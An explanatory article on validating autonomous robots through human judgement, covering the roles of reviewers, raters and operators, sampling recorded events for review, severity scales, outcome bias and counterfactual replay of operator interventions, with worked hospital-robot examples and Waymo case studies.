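# Human review of autonomous robots: judging edge cases, rating social behaviour and intervening

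## What human reviewers, raters and operators each contribute

Human-in-the-loop validation uses structured human judgement as part of the evidence that a robot is safe and acceptable in use. It applies to machines that share space with people and act for long stretches without instructions, such as delivery robots in hospital corridors, talking robots at reception desks, robot arms that learned a task from examples, and self-driving cars. In each of them, software called the policy chooses the robot's actions based on what it senses. Engineers usually test a policy with simulations and sensor measurements first, because such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and use human judgement for what those tests cannot assess.

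Reviewers study recordings of unusual events afterwards and decide what, if anything, went wrong. Raters judge how the robot treated the people it met. Operators step in while the robot is running to answer a request for help, steer it out of a corner or stop it. A claim that a robot "passed human review" means little unless readers know which of these jobs the humans did.

### Why collision counts and simulations leave gaps

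The natural unit for human review is the encounter, an episode in which the robot and a person affect each other, such as passing in a corridor. Researchers often score encounters by counting collisions. More than half of the papers surveyed in *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025) reported collision rates, but only about a quarter reported measures of comfort or intrusion.

A robot that rushes up behind a patient on crutches and stops a hand's breadth short avoids a collision but still frightens the patient, who may fall the next time. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2023) lists safety as one of eight principles for robots that move among people, along with comfort, politeness and legibility (whether onlookers can tell where the robot is heading). What counts as polite also depends on the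 errand. In the paper's example, a hospital robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor may put speed before politeness in a way that a mail robot in the same corridor may not. Distance measurements help somewhat. *RESONATE* (2026), a test bed for service robots, averages the robot's smallest distance to the nearest person, but an average can hide a single encounter that went badly. The paper still describes the choice of metrics as an open research problem.

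No traffic law settles right of way when a nurse and a robot reach a doorway together. If the nurse yields every time, the robot's record stays clean. *Spotting the Unfriendly Robot* (2025) points out that when a person and a robot evade each other, the usual metrics don't measure how much each of them did to resolve the conflict. Francis and colleagues relay an anecdote from robot developers about several robots that had good records around their own development teams but later collided with visitors. The likely explanation was that team members had learned, without noticing, to keep out of the robots' way.

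An edge case is a rare or ambiguous situation that the design and ordinary tests did not clearly cover. *Humans Are Needed in the Robotic Loop*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a hotel delivery robot that began sending strange error codes. Video showed that a drunk wedding guest had carried it up to his room to show his friends. Any one such event is unlikely, but Koopman argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that self-driving cars face so many kinds of edge cases that the combined risk is too large to ignore, and a rare event can still be deadly.

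Definitions of "edge case" vary, so two companies' lists of edge cases may not be comparable. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, limits the term to a single rare but plausible value within a scenario and calls a combination of such values a "corner case". *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) also includes situations that are new without being rare, as electric scooters were when they first appeared on the roads. Koopman goes further and includes anything under-represented in the data that trained the policy, however ordinary it looks to people. Under his definition, nobody can identify an edge case from a recording alone, because they would also need to know what was in the training data.

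Simulators can run many encounters without hurting anyone, but their pedestrians behave less variably than real people. Nguyen, Shcherbyna and colleagues (2026) complain in *GROVE* that researchers build small, fixed sets of scenes by hand and that most simulators give every pedestrian the same behavioural model. Their own program generates a wider range of scenes from written descriptions, though software still decides what the pedestrians do. *PopNavShift* (2026), a simulated stress test of robot navigation, acknowledges several simplifications: pedestrians are disks, they do not move in groups, the model leaves out the shape of walking aids and wheelchairs, and the robot receives perfect information about its immediate surroundings. These omissions are especially relevant to hospitals. Real people also bargain with robots for space or block them on purpose, in ways that *Vision-Language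 Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026) notes are missing from curated datasets. Simulation can still find faults and weed out bad policies before they reach a corridor, but a clean simulation is weak evidence of how a robot will behave on a ward at visiting time.

### Five roles and their blind spots

*An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) summarises Scholtz's well-known list of human roles in robotics: supervisor, operator, mechanic, peer and bystander. The list groups people by how they interact with the robot, but validation requires grouping them by the evidence they can give.

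| Role | What the person sees | When the person judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer: a trained person who judges a recorded event | Video, sensor data and logs, with the freedom to pause and rewind | After the event, often days later |
| Participant: a person who met the robot and then rates that encounter | The robot itself, from one position, usually in the middle of doing something else | Straight after the encounter, or later from memory |
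| Observer: a person who rates or labels an encounter from a recording, without having been in it | A clip, from whatever angle the camera had | Any time after the event |
| Remote operator: a person who supports a running robot from elsewhere | Live camera and sensor data on a screen | While the robot runs or waits |
| Safety operator: a person beside or inside the robot who can stop it or take over | The robot and its surroundings directly | On the spot, sometimes in a fraction of a second |

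The reviewer has the most information and the most time, and also knows the outcome. Knowing the outcome helps but can distort judgement, because a risky manoeuvre looks better after it has succeeded. The reviewer cannot recover anything the sensors did not record, including the state of mind of the people in the video. A man who steps aside for the robot may be frightened or just polite, and the video can look the same in either case.

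Participants know how an encounter with the robot felt, so some researchers, according to Francis and colleagues, treat people's ratings of a robot in its real setting as the gold standard. But participants don't know what the robot had detected or whether it was already braking. Someone startled by a robot that would never have touched her may give it a terrible score, while someone looking at her phone may be content with a robot that missed her heel by a centimetre. Both ratings are honest, but neither is a good measure of how close the robot came to hurting anyone.

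Reviewers and observers both watch recordings, but reviewers apply written criteria to decide what happened and whether it was acceptable, while observers give an impression or a label. Observers are useful partly because many of them can watch the same clip and an analyst can compare their answers. This is impossible with participants because each encounter happens only once, to whoever was there. However, observers can report only how an encounter looks from outside, not how it felt when the robot came up from behind.

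The other two roles involve interventions. An intervention is any human act that changes what a running robot does or was about to do, from confirming that a path is clear to hitting the emergency stop. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) describes how supervising operators assess the robot's state, work out the situation from what they can see, and then guide the robot or take over its controls to prevent problems such as getting stuck.

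A remote operator's role depends largely on what the robot does with the operator's input. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) uses this to distinguish remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, the input goes to the software that interprets the scene or plans the route, and the vehicle still drives itself, whereas in remote driving the input goes directly to the controls. An operator with a steering wheel may still be only assisting, since the vehicle's software may treat a turn of the wheel as a hint about which way to go round an obstacle. In both cases the operator sees processed sensor data, because software on the vehicle must encode the data for the network and software at the desk must decode it and may alter it for display. The operator may also join partway through an incident. Koopman asks whether a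 remote assistant can tell if a pedestrian lying on the ground tripped or was struck by the car, when this happened before the call for help.

A safety operator watches the robot without a screen in between, and Francis and colleagues want one present when researchers try an untested policy on a real robot that lacks an automatic safety layer. But stopping the robot prevents anyone from seeing what it would have done next, and it may have been about to brake. Engineers can later run the recorded sensor data through the policy to get a fair estimate of its next command, but they cannot find out whether the patient would have stepped back or forward.

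### A person in the system and a person as an instrument

An operator who tells a stuck robot which way to turn is part of the running system. If the operator is slow or wrong, the system performs worse, and a competent test of the whole system will show that. A reviewer who watches the recording the next morning and marks it "acceptable" is measuring the robot's behaviour. If the reviewer is wrong, the mistake changes the evidence about what the robot did but not the behaviour itself, and no one can detect the mistake from the final tally.

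Some human actions serve as both protection and measurement. A safety operator presses stop to protect a patient, and a month later an analyst counts the stops to gauge how well the robot is doing. An unnecessary stop delays the robot by a few seconds, but it makes the robot look worse in the analyst's count, while a needed stop that a tired operator misses makes it look better. Similarly, a good safety record earned with an operator present reflects the robot and operator together, so it does not show that the robot would be as safe alone.

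Engineers check how far a thermometer's readings stray before they trust it, but they are often less strict with people. Pendrill and Petersson (2015) set out to treat people as measurement instruments and found the science "in its infancy". Both traceability, the chain that links a reading to an agreed reference, and uncertainty, the stated margin of error, were poorly developed. *Workshop Report* (Bagchi, Aksu and colleagues, 2020), published by the US standards institute NIST, still found few consistent metrics for how effectively people and robots interact. Ratings also depend on who gives them. Developers told Francis and colleagues that handlers who managed robots in daily use forgave errors most readily, followed by robot researchers and then newcomers to robots. A company that has its own handlers rate its robot may therefore get generous ratings.

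A made-up example, with round figures to keep the arithmetic easy, illustrates how much damage an unknown error can do. A hospital's delivery robot carries medicines and meals between wards and has logged 100,000 corridor encounters. The people responsible for it must show that fewer than 1 encounter in 1,000 is unacceptable.

A requirement like this belongs in a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), which deals with automated vehicles, stresses that a safety case needs an argument connecting the evidence to the claim in a given context, as well as the evidence itself. For the hospital, the claim is the rate of 1 in 1,000, the context is this robot in these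 corridors, and the evidence will come largely from people.

Both "encounter" and "unacceptable" need definitions before anyone calculates the rate. If the log records a new encounter whenever a person appears on camera, the total will include many people who never noticed the robot, and the rate will fall even though the robot has not improved. "Unacceptable" has to cover much more than collisions. The hospital might include forcing a patient with a walking frame to back up, or delaying a bed on its way to surgery.

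With 100,000 encounters in this log, the robot meets the requirement if fewer than 100 were unacceptable. Suppose the true number is 50, and a reviewer watches every recording. The reviewer catches all 50 but also wrongly marks 1 in every 1,000 acceptable encounters as unacceptable. That adds about 100 false alarms, so the reported count is about 150 and the robot fails even though it meets the requirement. Now suppose the true number is 150, and a different reviewer raises no false alarms but misses half of the unacceptable encounters. The reported count is 75, so the robot passes even though it doesn't meet the requirement.

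Each reviewer judged at least 99.9% of the recordings correctly but still got the verdict wrong. If the hospital had known their error rates, it could have corrected both results by subtracting about 100 from the first count and doubling the second. Without those rates, it can't tell that either count is wrong.

The example also generously assumes that somebody watches every recording. At 30 seconds per encounter, one person would need about 833 hours to watch 100,000 recordings, or nearly 21 forty-hour weeks with no breaks. A real hospital would show its reviewers only some of the recordings, and the count would then depend on which ones.

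## Choosing which recorded events people review

A hospital with 100,000 robot recordings and a handful of reviewers has to choose which recordings they watch. It wants to find failures so that engineers can fix them, and to estimate how often failures happen. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a study of language models for program code, scores methods of picking test cases on these two aims separately. The distinction matters just as much for robots, because picking the recordings that look worst helps reviewers find failures but doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often they happen.

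### Where candidate events come from

Interventions are the easiest candidates to collect because the log records when somebody pressed stop or took over. They leave out anything the operator failed to notice, and a robot that runs without supervision produces none at all. An operator's own mistake can also look like routine help in a list of interventions. In March 2026 a delivery robot from Coco Robotics hit a glass bus shelter in Chicago. The company partly blamed a remote operator who had decided to go round a post by way of the shelter, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026).

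Automatic triggers are rules that a program applies to the whole log to flag events such as hard braking, a pass within 30 centimetres of a person, or a moment when the policy's confidence was low. *Integrated Scenario-based Analysis* (2024) describes how SHRP 2, a large American study of ordinary drivers, used an algorithm to look for harsh accelerations, swerves and activations of safety systems. People then labelled the confirmed events by hand.

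A braking trigger works only if the robot detects something to brake for. Two days before the Coco crash, a Serve Robotics robot drove through the glass of another Chicago shelter after three of its sensors failed at once, according to the company's chief executive. A robot that does not detect the glass does not brake, and its distance readings look safe. An impact sensor would flag the crash, but not a near miss on the previous trip. Confidence triggers can also miss errors, because a policy can have a high confidence score when it is wrong. Some bad behaviour involves no sudden movement. CBS News reports that the biggest theme in Chicago residents' feedback about delivery robots was obstruction, such as robots stopping in the middle of a pavement or crossing.

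Complaints from outside fill part of that gap, but most people never complain. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues found a comparable shortfall at a Swedish hospital in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (2014). Nurses and doctors reviewed 960 randomly selected patient records and found 271 cases of harm connected with medical care, only 17 of which (6.3%) were in the hospital's voluntary reporting system. That percentage won't carry over to robots, but there is little reason to expect a visitor startled by a robot to report more diligently than hospital staff. Reviewers can use a complaint to choose which recording to pull, but they still need to check what happened. In *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, Government Technology reports that a man who tripped over a Serve robot said he needed stitches, while the company said he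 walked away without visible marks.

A random sample is chosen without rules about what a failure looks like, so it can include kinds of failure that no one anticipated. But when failures are rare, reviewers must watch many recordings to find a few. If 1 encounter in 1,000 is bad, 2,000 random recordings will contain about two bad ones. Reviewers also can't draw a random sample of all encounters if the robot saves video only when a trigger fires.

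### Searching a fleet's logs

Choosing events to review is harder for car fleets than for hospitals. *SMc2f* (2026) reports that a single self-driving car can produce terabytes of data an hour, and that the traditional way to search it is with structured queries and hand-written rules. Such rules can find only the kinds of events their writers anticipated. Newer tools let an analyst describe an event in plain words. *RefAV* (2025) tests this approach with 10,000 descriptions over 1,000 driving logs and finds that off-the-shelf vision-language models (models that take in both images and text) do poorly.

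The choice of search tool can greatly affect how many relevant scenes are found. *Semantic-Drive* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) compared its own system, which combines an object detector with several reasoning models, with CLIP, a widely used model that matches images to text. CLIP's recall, the share of relevant scenes it found, was 47.5%, against 96.6% for the new system. Recall can only be calculated when the relevant scenes are already known, as they are in a benchmark but not in a new fleet log.

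Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *WOD-E2E* how Waymo selected driving events for human review. They divided driving logs into 11 categories, such as construction, cut-ins and debris, and wrote criteria for most of them, for example "uniformed pedestrians directing traffic". Rules based on the car's automatic labels, together with a multimodal language model, then reduced 6,391,012 miles of driving to 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of those miles, or about 0.03% of the original total.

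It is safer to treat the 0.03% as a minimum, although Xu and colleagues take it as a sign of how rare these events are in real driving. The reviewers removed false alarms from the 6,888 miles, but the case study includes no check of the other 99.9%, so the figure leaves out any events the automatic step missed.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, used a vision-language model to score more than 100,000 clips from the self-driving company Motional from 1 to 10. Clips that scored 5 or more went to experts, who confirmed 81.72% of them. The researchers instructed the model to give a high score only if something unusual had changed the car's behaviour. This rule suits a dataset about driving decisions, but in a safety review it would discard clips in which the car should have slowed for a pedestrian but didn't. Huang and colleagues also warn that their difficulty scores do not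 show how often the scored events occur in routine driving.

### The random audit of unflagged events

Suppose the hospital's triggers flag 1,000 of the 100,000 encounters, and reviewers who watch all 1,000 find 120 unacceptable. Then 12% of the flagged encounters were real problems, but this is not the failure rate for all encounters. Dividing 120 by 100,000 gives a failure rate of 1.2 in 1,000, which assumes that the other 99,000 encounters were all acceptable. The flagged recordings can't test that assumption, because reviewers would find the same 120 whether the unflagged encounters included no failures or 5,000.

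So the reviewers also watch 2,000 encounters drawn at random from the 99,000 unflagged ones, and find 4 more unacceptable encounters. Each recording in the sample represents 99,000 / 2,000 = 49.5 encounters, so an estimated 4 × 49.5 = 198 unacceptable encounters went unflagged.

| Group | Encounters | Watched | Found unacceptable | Estimated total | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 120 | 120 | Not needed, since reviewers watched them all |
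| Unflagged | 99,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 198 | 54 to 507 |
| All | 100,000 | 3,000 | 124 | 318 | 174 to 627 |

The estimated overall failure rate is the average of the groups' sample failure rates, weighted by each group's share of all encounters. Here that is 0.01 × 120/1,000 + 0.99 × 4/2,000 = 0.00318, or about 3.2 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the stratified estimate and the groups "strata". Pooling the samples would give 124 failures in 3,000 encounters, or about 41 in 1,000, which is about 13 times too high because the reviewers watched every flagged encounter but only 2% of the rest.

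The interval comes from the Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events. A count of 4 could plausibly come from a process that averages anywhere from 1.09 to 10.24 events, and multiplying those limits by 49.5 gives 54 and 507 missed encounters. The overall rate is therefore between 1.7 and 6.3 in 1,000. The triggers caught 120 of an estimated 318 bad encounters, or about 38%, but the true share could be anywhere from 19% to 69%.

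If the 2,000 sampled recordings had contained no unacceptable encounters, the unflagged group could still have contained up to about 150, at 95% confidence. Each mistake reviewers make in the sample also changes the estimate by about 50. A reviewer who wrongly marks 1 in every 1,000 acceptable encounters as unacceptable would produce about 2 of the 4 failures found in the random sample, so a second person should check every failure found there.

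Real audits have the same problem. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TriDrive*, tested systems that warn inattentive drivers, using 159 clips from around alerts and 40 from stretches with no alert. Among the events with driver assistance switched on, five from the stretches with no alert accounted for 99.7% of the total weight. One version of the system caught an estimated 41% of events, with an interval from 0 to 93%. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which checks records of software agents, aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged cases per benchmark and also had wide intervals. A few dozen unflagged recordings may show that the triggers miss events, but they are too few to measure how many.

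Analysts often need to estimate how many flagged events are real before reviewers have watched them all. Waymo's *Behavioral event detection and rate estimation for autonomous vehicle evaluation* (2023) describes a method that uses tiers of reviewers. Junior reviewers reject the obvious false alarms and pass the rest to senior reviewers, and analysts correct for the events left unwatched at each tier. If the junior tier has watched a random 500 of 1,000 candidates and passed on 100, and the senior tier has watched a random 50 of those and confirmed 20, the estimate is 20 × 2 × 2 = 80, because each tier watched half of its events.

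With several groups and tiers, the simple Poisson interval no longer fits, and the usual substitutes can be badly overconfident. In the Waymo paper's simulation of rare events, two standard methods for a 90% interval contained the true rate as little as 60% of the time when reviewers had watched few candidates. An interval based on the Gamma distribution contained it 97% of the time, though it was up to three times as wide. For safety events, the wider interval is the better choice. But the method assumes that the algorithms flag every real event. The paper acknowledges that this is hard to check, because missed events are scattered thinly among a huge number of harmless recordings. The hospital checks it with the random audit, and the wide interval of 19% to 69% shows that a precise estimate requires people to review many recordings.

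### Dividing the hours

At 30 seconds each, the 1,000 flagged recordings take about 8 hours to watch and the 2,000 random ones about 17. If the hospital cared only about the rate, it could use Neyman allocation, a standard rule that samples each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of the outcomes within it. The hospital would then review about 200 flagged recordings and 2,800 unflagged ones, which would lower the standard error of the estimated total from about 98 to about 85. But reviewers would miss about 95 of the 120 flagged failures, so the causes of those failures would not be fixed.

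Drawing all 3,000 recordings at random from the whole log would give a standard error of about 101, only slightly worse than the original plan's, but reviewers would find only 9 or 10 bad encounters instead of 124. The triggers are useful for finding failures but make the estimated rate only slightly more precise.

A sensible plan is to watch every flagged event while time allows and give the remaining hours to the random sample. If the flagged queue grows too long, the hospital can watch a random part of it and weight the results, as Waymo does. It should not cut the random sample whenever the queue is long, because it would then miss the unflagged failures in its busiest weeks. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many recordings, or some 67 hours of watching.

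Splitting the unflagged group can help. Encounters that nearly set off a trigger, such as a pass at 40 centimetres when the limit was 30, can form a separate group with a higher chance of selection. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) points out that nobody can find the ideal split in advance, because it depends on answers the reviewers haven't given yet. Last month's review results are a reasonable guide.

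### Merging duplicates and keeping some events back

One bad encounter can set off several triggers, lead an operator to press stop and bring in a complaint the next day. Counting these separately would record one failure several times. Wang and colleagues merged alerts that fell close together, using a ten-second guard. The hospital can instead link every flag to its encounter and record its source. A time window alone can group flags incorrectly. If the window is short, a robot stuck in a doorway for 20 minutes becomes dozens of events, and if it is long, encounters with two patients who pass within seconds of each other become one.

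Each encounter must also belong to exactly one group, so that none is counted twice. If a complaint concerns an encounter that no trigger flagged, the hospital can either move that encounter from the unflagged pool to a separate complaints group before drawing the sample, or leave it in the pool and count it only if the draw picks it.

Engineers should not see some of the recorded events, because once they have adjusted the policy to handle an event, its success on that event is weak evidence that it will handle the next one. Xu and colleagues set aside 1,505 of their 4,021 driving segments for testing and withheld the last 8 seconds of each. Some cities appear only in that test set. Huang and colleagues kept 1,000 of 20,000 clips private. A hospital could hold back a random fifth of its reviewed events, plus everything from one ward. It should keep near-copies in the same set. If fifty recordings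 of a robot stalling at the same lift were split between the two sets, the engineers would in effect have seen the test events. Reviewers still need to watch the held-back events promptly. If one reveals an urgent hazard, they should tell the engineers and remove the event from the test set.

### Signs of a failing selection

If reviewers agree with nearly every flag, the triggers are probably so strict that they catch only blatant cases. Waymo deliberately accepts many false alarms to avoid this. A sudden fall in flags after a software update is also a warning sign if the failure rate in the random sample doesn't change. The new policy may brake gently enough to avoid setting off the braking trigger without treating anyone better. Wards or night shifts that never produce a flag are also worth checking, since a camera may be faulty or the threshold may not suit a narrow corridor.

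The clearest sign that the triggers are missing events is a complaint about an event none of them flagged. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, began its inquiry into Waymo cars passing stopped school buses after a media report, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) described the likelihood of earlier similar incidents as high. When such a complaint arrives, reviewers should find the recording, work out why no trigger flagged it, write a rule that would have, and run that rule on the old logs to count similar events.

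## Judging a recorded event

Once the hospital has chosen its recordings, reviewers have to judge each one in a way that other people can check. A remark such as "robot too close" is hard to count or dispute. If every reviewer answers the same fixed questions, the hospital can compare their answers and see which questions they disagree on.

### What the reviewer sees and answers

The reviewer needs the video from every camera, synchronized with the robot's speed, its distance to the nearest person, the objects it detected and the commands its policy sent. Video alone can't show whether the robot failed to detect a patient or detected her and carried on, and engineers would fix the two faults differently. The hospital should not tell the reviewer why a recording is in the queue, because a reviewer who knows that a patient complained can already guess how the encounter ended.

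On the form, the reviewer records what happened, how severe it was or could have been, whether the robot's behaviour was acceptable, what the robot should have done, and the likely cause. Playback stops just before anyone intervened or, if nobody did, one second before the robot came closest to a person. The reviewer judges the robot's behaviour before watching the rest.

Severity needs a scale with a concrete description, or anchor, for each level. Otherwise one reviewer's "moderate" is another's "minor". A hospital could use this one:

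| Level | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody changes course or reacts |
| 1 | Someone steps aside or waits a few seconds |
| 2 | Someone is startled, has to back up, or feels a light touch that causes no injury |
| 3 | Someone has an injury that first aid can treat, such as a bruise |
| 4 | Someone has an injury that needs more than first aid, such as a broken hip, or dies |

Here is the form for an invented event, in which a safety operator was walking behind a robot delivering lunches:

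| Question | Reviewer's answer | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The robot entered the corridor at 0.9 m/s. A patient with a walking frame was standing in a doorway 3 m ahead. The robot kept its speed for 2.2 seconds, until it was 1 m from the frame. | Before the ending |
| How severe could it have been? | Level 4. The robot was about a second from hitting the frame, and the patient could have fallen and broken a hip. | Before the ending |
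| Was the behaviour acceptable? | No. The written limit is 0.5 m/s within 1.5 m of anyone using a walking aid. | Before the ending |
| What should the robot have done? | Slowed down when the frame came into view and stopped at least 1 m away. | Before the ending |
| What happened next, and how severe was it? | The operator pressed stop. The robot halted 20 cm from the frame and the patient stepped back without stumbling. Level 2. | After the ending |
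| What was the likely cause? | The robot labelled the frame as furniture and did not detect the patient behind it. Moderate confidence; an engineer should check. | After the ending |

The first answer should describe only what the recording shows. "The robot ignored the patient", for example, is already a guess about the cause. For potential severity, the reviewer should consider only what could plausibly happen in the next few seconds if the robot carried on and the person did something ordinary. Almost any encounter could end in death through a chain of accidents, so without that limit most ratings would rise to level 4.

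The car industry's severity classes are too coarse for a hospital. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) sorts contacts involving Waymo's cars into classes from S0, where no injury is expected, to S3, where critical injuries are possible. It puts 30 of the 47 contacts in S0. In a hospital corridor nearly every event would be an S0, so the class would not distinguish a visitor who stepped aside from a patient who had to back away.

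Acceptability is separate from severity because a robot can behave well in an encounter that ends badly. If a visitor walks backwards into a parked robot and falls, the severity may be high even though the robot did nothing wrong. The reviewer can check the verdict by asking what the robot should have done. If the reviewer can't name a better action, either the behaviour was acceptable or the mistake came earlier, perhaps when the robot entered the corridor too fast. Some of the hospital's criteria concern effects, such as forcing a patient to back up, and the reviewer can apply those only after watching the ending.

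### Why the recording stops early

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on how people judge a decision when they know how it turned out. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a bypass operation for a 55-year-old man with chest pain, knowing that the operation kills 8% of patients. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions. Across all the matched cases, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 higher.

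The second experiment suggests part of the reason. People gave more weight to the arguments for a doctor's decision when it turned out well, but they didn't do this when the patient had made the decision.

A bad result can be fair evidence that the doctor overlooked something. The third experiment ruled out that explanation by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people gave him an average of 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. In the fourth experiment, people rated a doctor as slightly less competent after a bad outcome, even though somebody else had operated. In the fifth, each of 111 students saw only one outcome. Those who saw another student win were more willing to let that student choose for them, even in a version where the losing student had made the better choices.

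Telling reviewers to disregard the outcome probably won't solve this. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students in the first experiment whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Among the 44 people who said outcomes should not count, the gap was still 0.75.

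In the corridor event, a reviewer who sees the patient step back unharmed may decide that the robot came close but behaved acceptably. If she had fallen, the same reviewer might call its approach inexcusable. Baron and Hershey suggest re-analysing a decision from the viewpoint of the person who made it, as it was at the time. This is easier with a robot than with a doctor, because the log records the sensor data the policy had.

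Stopping the recording before the outcome is a stronger safeguard, since reviewers can't be swayed by an ending they haven't seen. But this is an inference from these experiments, because neither study had a group that rated the decisions without learning any outcome. The raters were also students and online volunteers reading short stories, not trained reviewers watching robots.

The pause can also suggest to reviewers that something is about to go wrong. The hospital should therefore pause harmless recordings by the same rule, and its random sample of unflagged encounters will supply plenty of them. Reviewers may change their verdict after seeing the ending if they write down why, and the form should keep both verdicts. Sometimes the ending reveals a relevant fact, such as a child who had been hidden behind the door. If reviewers often switch to "unacceptable" after a fall and can point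 to nothing new except the fall, their reviews show outcome bias.

### A second reviewer and an adjudicator

A second reviewer should fill in the same form without seeing the first reviewer's answers. This reviewer should see the events that the first marked unacceptable and a random share of those marked acceptable, mixed together so that the queue doesn't reveal the first verdict. Checking only the events marked unacceptable saves time, but it can only lower the count of failures, because it removes false alarms and never recovers a failure that the first reviewer missed.

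When the two reviewers disagree on acceptability, or by more than one level on severity, a third person adjudicates. The adjudicator reads both sets of reasons without seeing the reviewers' names, watches the recording with the same pause, and decides by the written criteria. Some disagreements arise because a reviewer overlooked something, such as the walking frame, and others because the criteria are unclear. Suppose the patient had been leaning on a drip stand, and the reviewers disagreed about whether it counted as a walking aid. The adjudicator should settle the case and rewrite the rule, and reviewers should then recheck earlier events that involved drip stands.

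The hospital should keep the reviewers' original answers after adjudication, since agreement coefficients are meaningless if everyone's answers have been changed to match. Reviewers who agree can still be wrong, because two people with the same training and the same poor camera angle can both miss a patient's stumble.

### Replaying the event without the intervention

Because the operator stopped the robot, reviewers cannot tell from the recording whether it would otherwise have hit the frame. Counterfactual replay uses simulation to estimate what would have happened had nobody intervened.

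Schwall and colleagues describe how Waymo simulated in 2020 what would have happened if the operator had not taken over. Engineers started each simulation from the car's recorded position and motion just before the takeover and let the driving software continue. They used the software version that had been in the car that day, because later versions had been improved using lessons from these same events. They then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of another road user. If it did, they replaced that road user's recorded movement with a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision, and ran the simulation again. If the two still made contact, the engineers estimated the severity from what the car hit, the speed and the angle.

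The data covered 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators in 2019 and 65,000 miles driven with nobody at the wheel from 2019 to September 2020, all in the Phoenix, Arizona, area. Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts, 18 actual and 29 simulated. The cars made contact 20 times on the road, but the researchers counted two of those as simulated because the replay predicted a worse collision without the operator. More than 99.9% of operator takeovers led to no simulated contact. However, five of the eight most severe contacts were simulated, so counting only actual contacts would have left out most of the worst ones.

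The second simulation is necessary because other people react to the car. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian. Its operator sees that the pedestrian isn't crossing, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind has no reason to brake. If a replay without the takeover copies that driver's recorded movement, it shows a rear-end collision that an alert driver would have avoided.

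The replacement model also depends on assumptions. In one event, another driver was coming the wrong way down the Waymo car's lane at night. The engineers assumed that this driver was badly impaired or tired and would not have swerved, so the replay ended with the other vehicle hitting the stopped Waymo car at 29 mph. An attentive driver might have avoided the crash. Waymo's model also gave only one response to each situation, although people's responses vary. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated collisions might never have happened and that some events that were harmless in simulation might have ended in a crash. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes closed-course tests of whether the simulator represented the car correctly, but such tests can't establish how another person would have reacted.

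For the corridor event, suppose a replay shows that the robot would have started braking by itself 0.4 seconds after the operator pressed stop. It would have travelled another 36 cm in that time. The real robot stopped 20 cm from the frame, so the simulated robot would have needed 16 cm more room. If the patient stood still, the robot would have hit the frame at reduced speed. If she stepped back half a metre, it would have missed, and if she stepped forward, it would have hit her sooner and harder. The engineers should report all three results, because the recording doesn't show which one was most likely.

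Reviewers should give their verdict before they see any replay. In Baron and Hershey's gambling experiment, people rated a man who took a certain $200 instead of a gamble. His average rating was 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost, but 9.3 when they learned that it would have won. Learning what would have happened can therefore bias a judgement much as learning the real outcome does.

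Newer research tools can also recreate what the cameras would have seen if the car had taken a different path. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) tests a driving model inside three-dimensional reconstructions of real drives. Once the simulated car leaves its recorded path, the original video no longer matches its view, so the simulator redraws every image from the car's new position.

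*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (2026) still moves only the car and leaves the recorded people as they were. Its results show that checking only for contact can miss danger. In one clip, the planner's car touched nobody within four seconds, so the overlap test registered nothing. But the gap to another road user had shrunk from 57.8 m to 3.4 m and was still closing at about 4 m/s, which left less than a second before contact. A replay should therefore record the smallest gap and the closing speed as well as any contact.

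### Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

Human reviews take time, so engineers would like to reuse them when the policy changes. Xu and colleagues built their Waymo dataset, WOD-E2E, partly for this purpose. Experts score several possible paths for one recorded moment, and a program can then score any new policy by how close its planned path is to the paths the experts scored.

The 4,021 segments, each 20 seconds long, come from an automatic search of Waymo's logs, with the results filtered by people. To check that the segments were unusual, Xu and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the rarity of scenes in several driving datasets from 0 to 100. Their dataset scored higher than the others throughout, and its rarest tenth averaged about 93. This check is not fully independent, because Gemini had also helped to find some of the segments.

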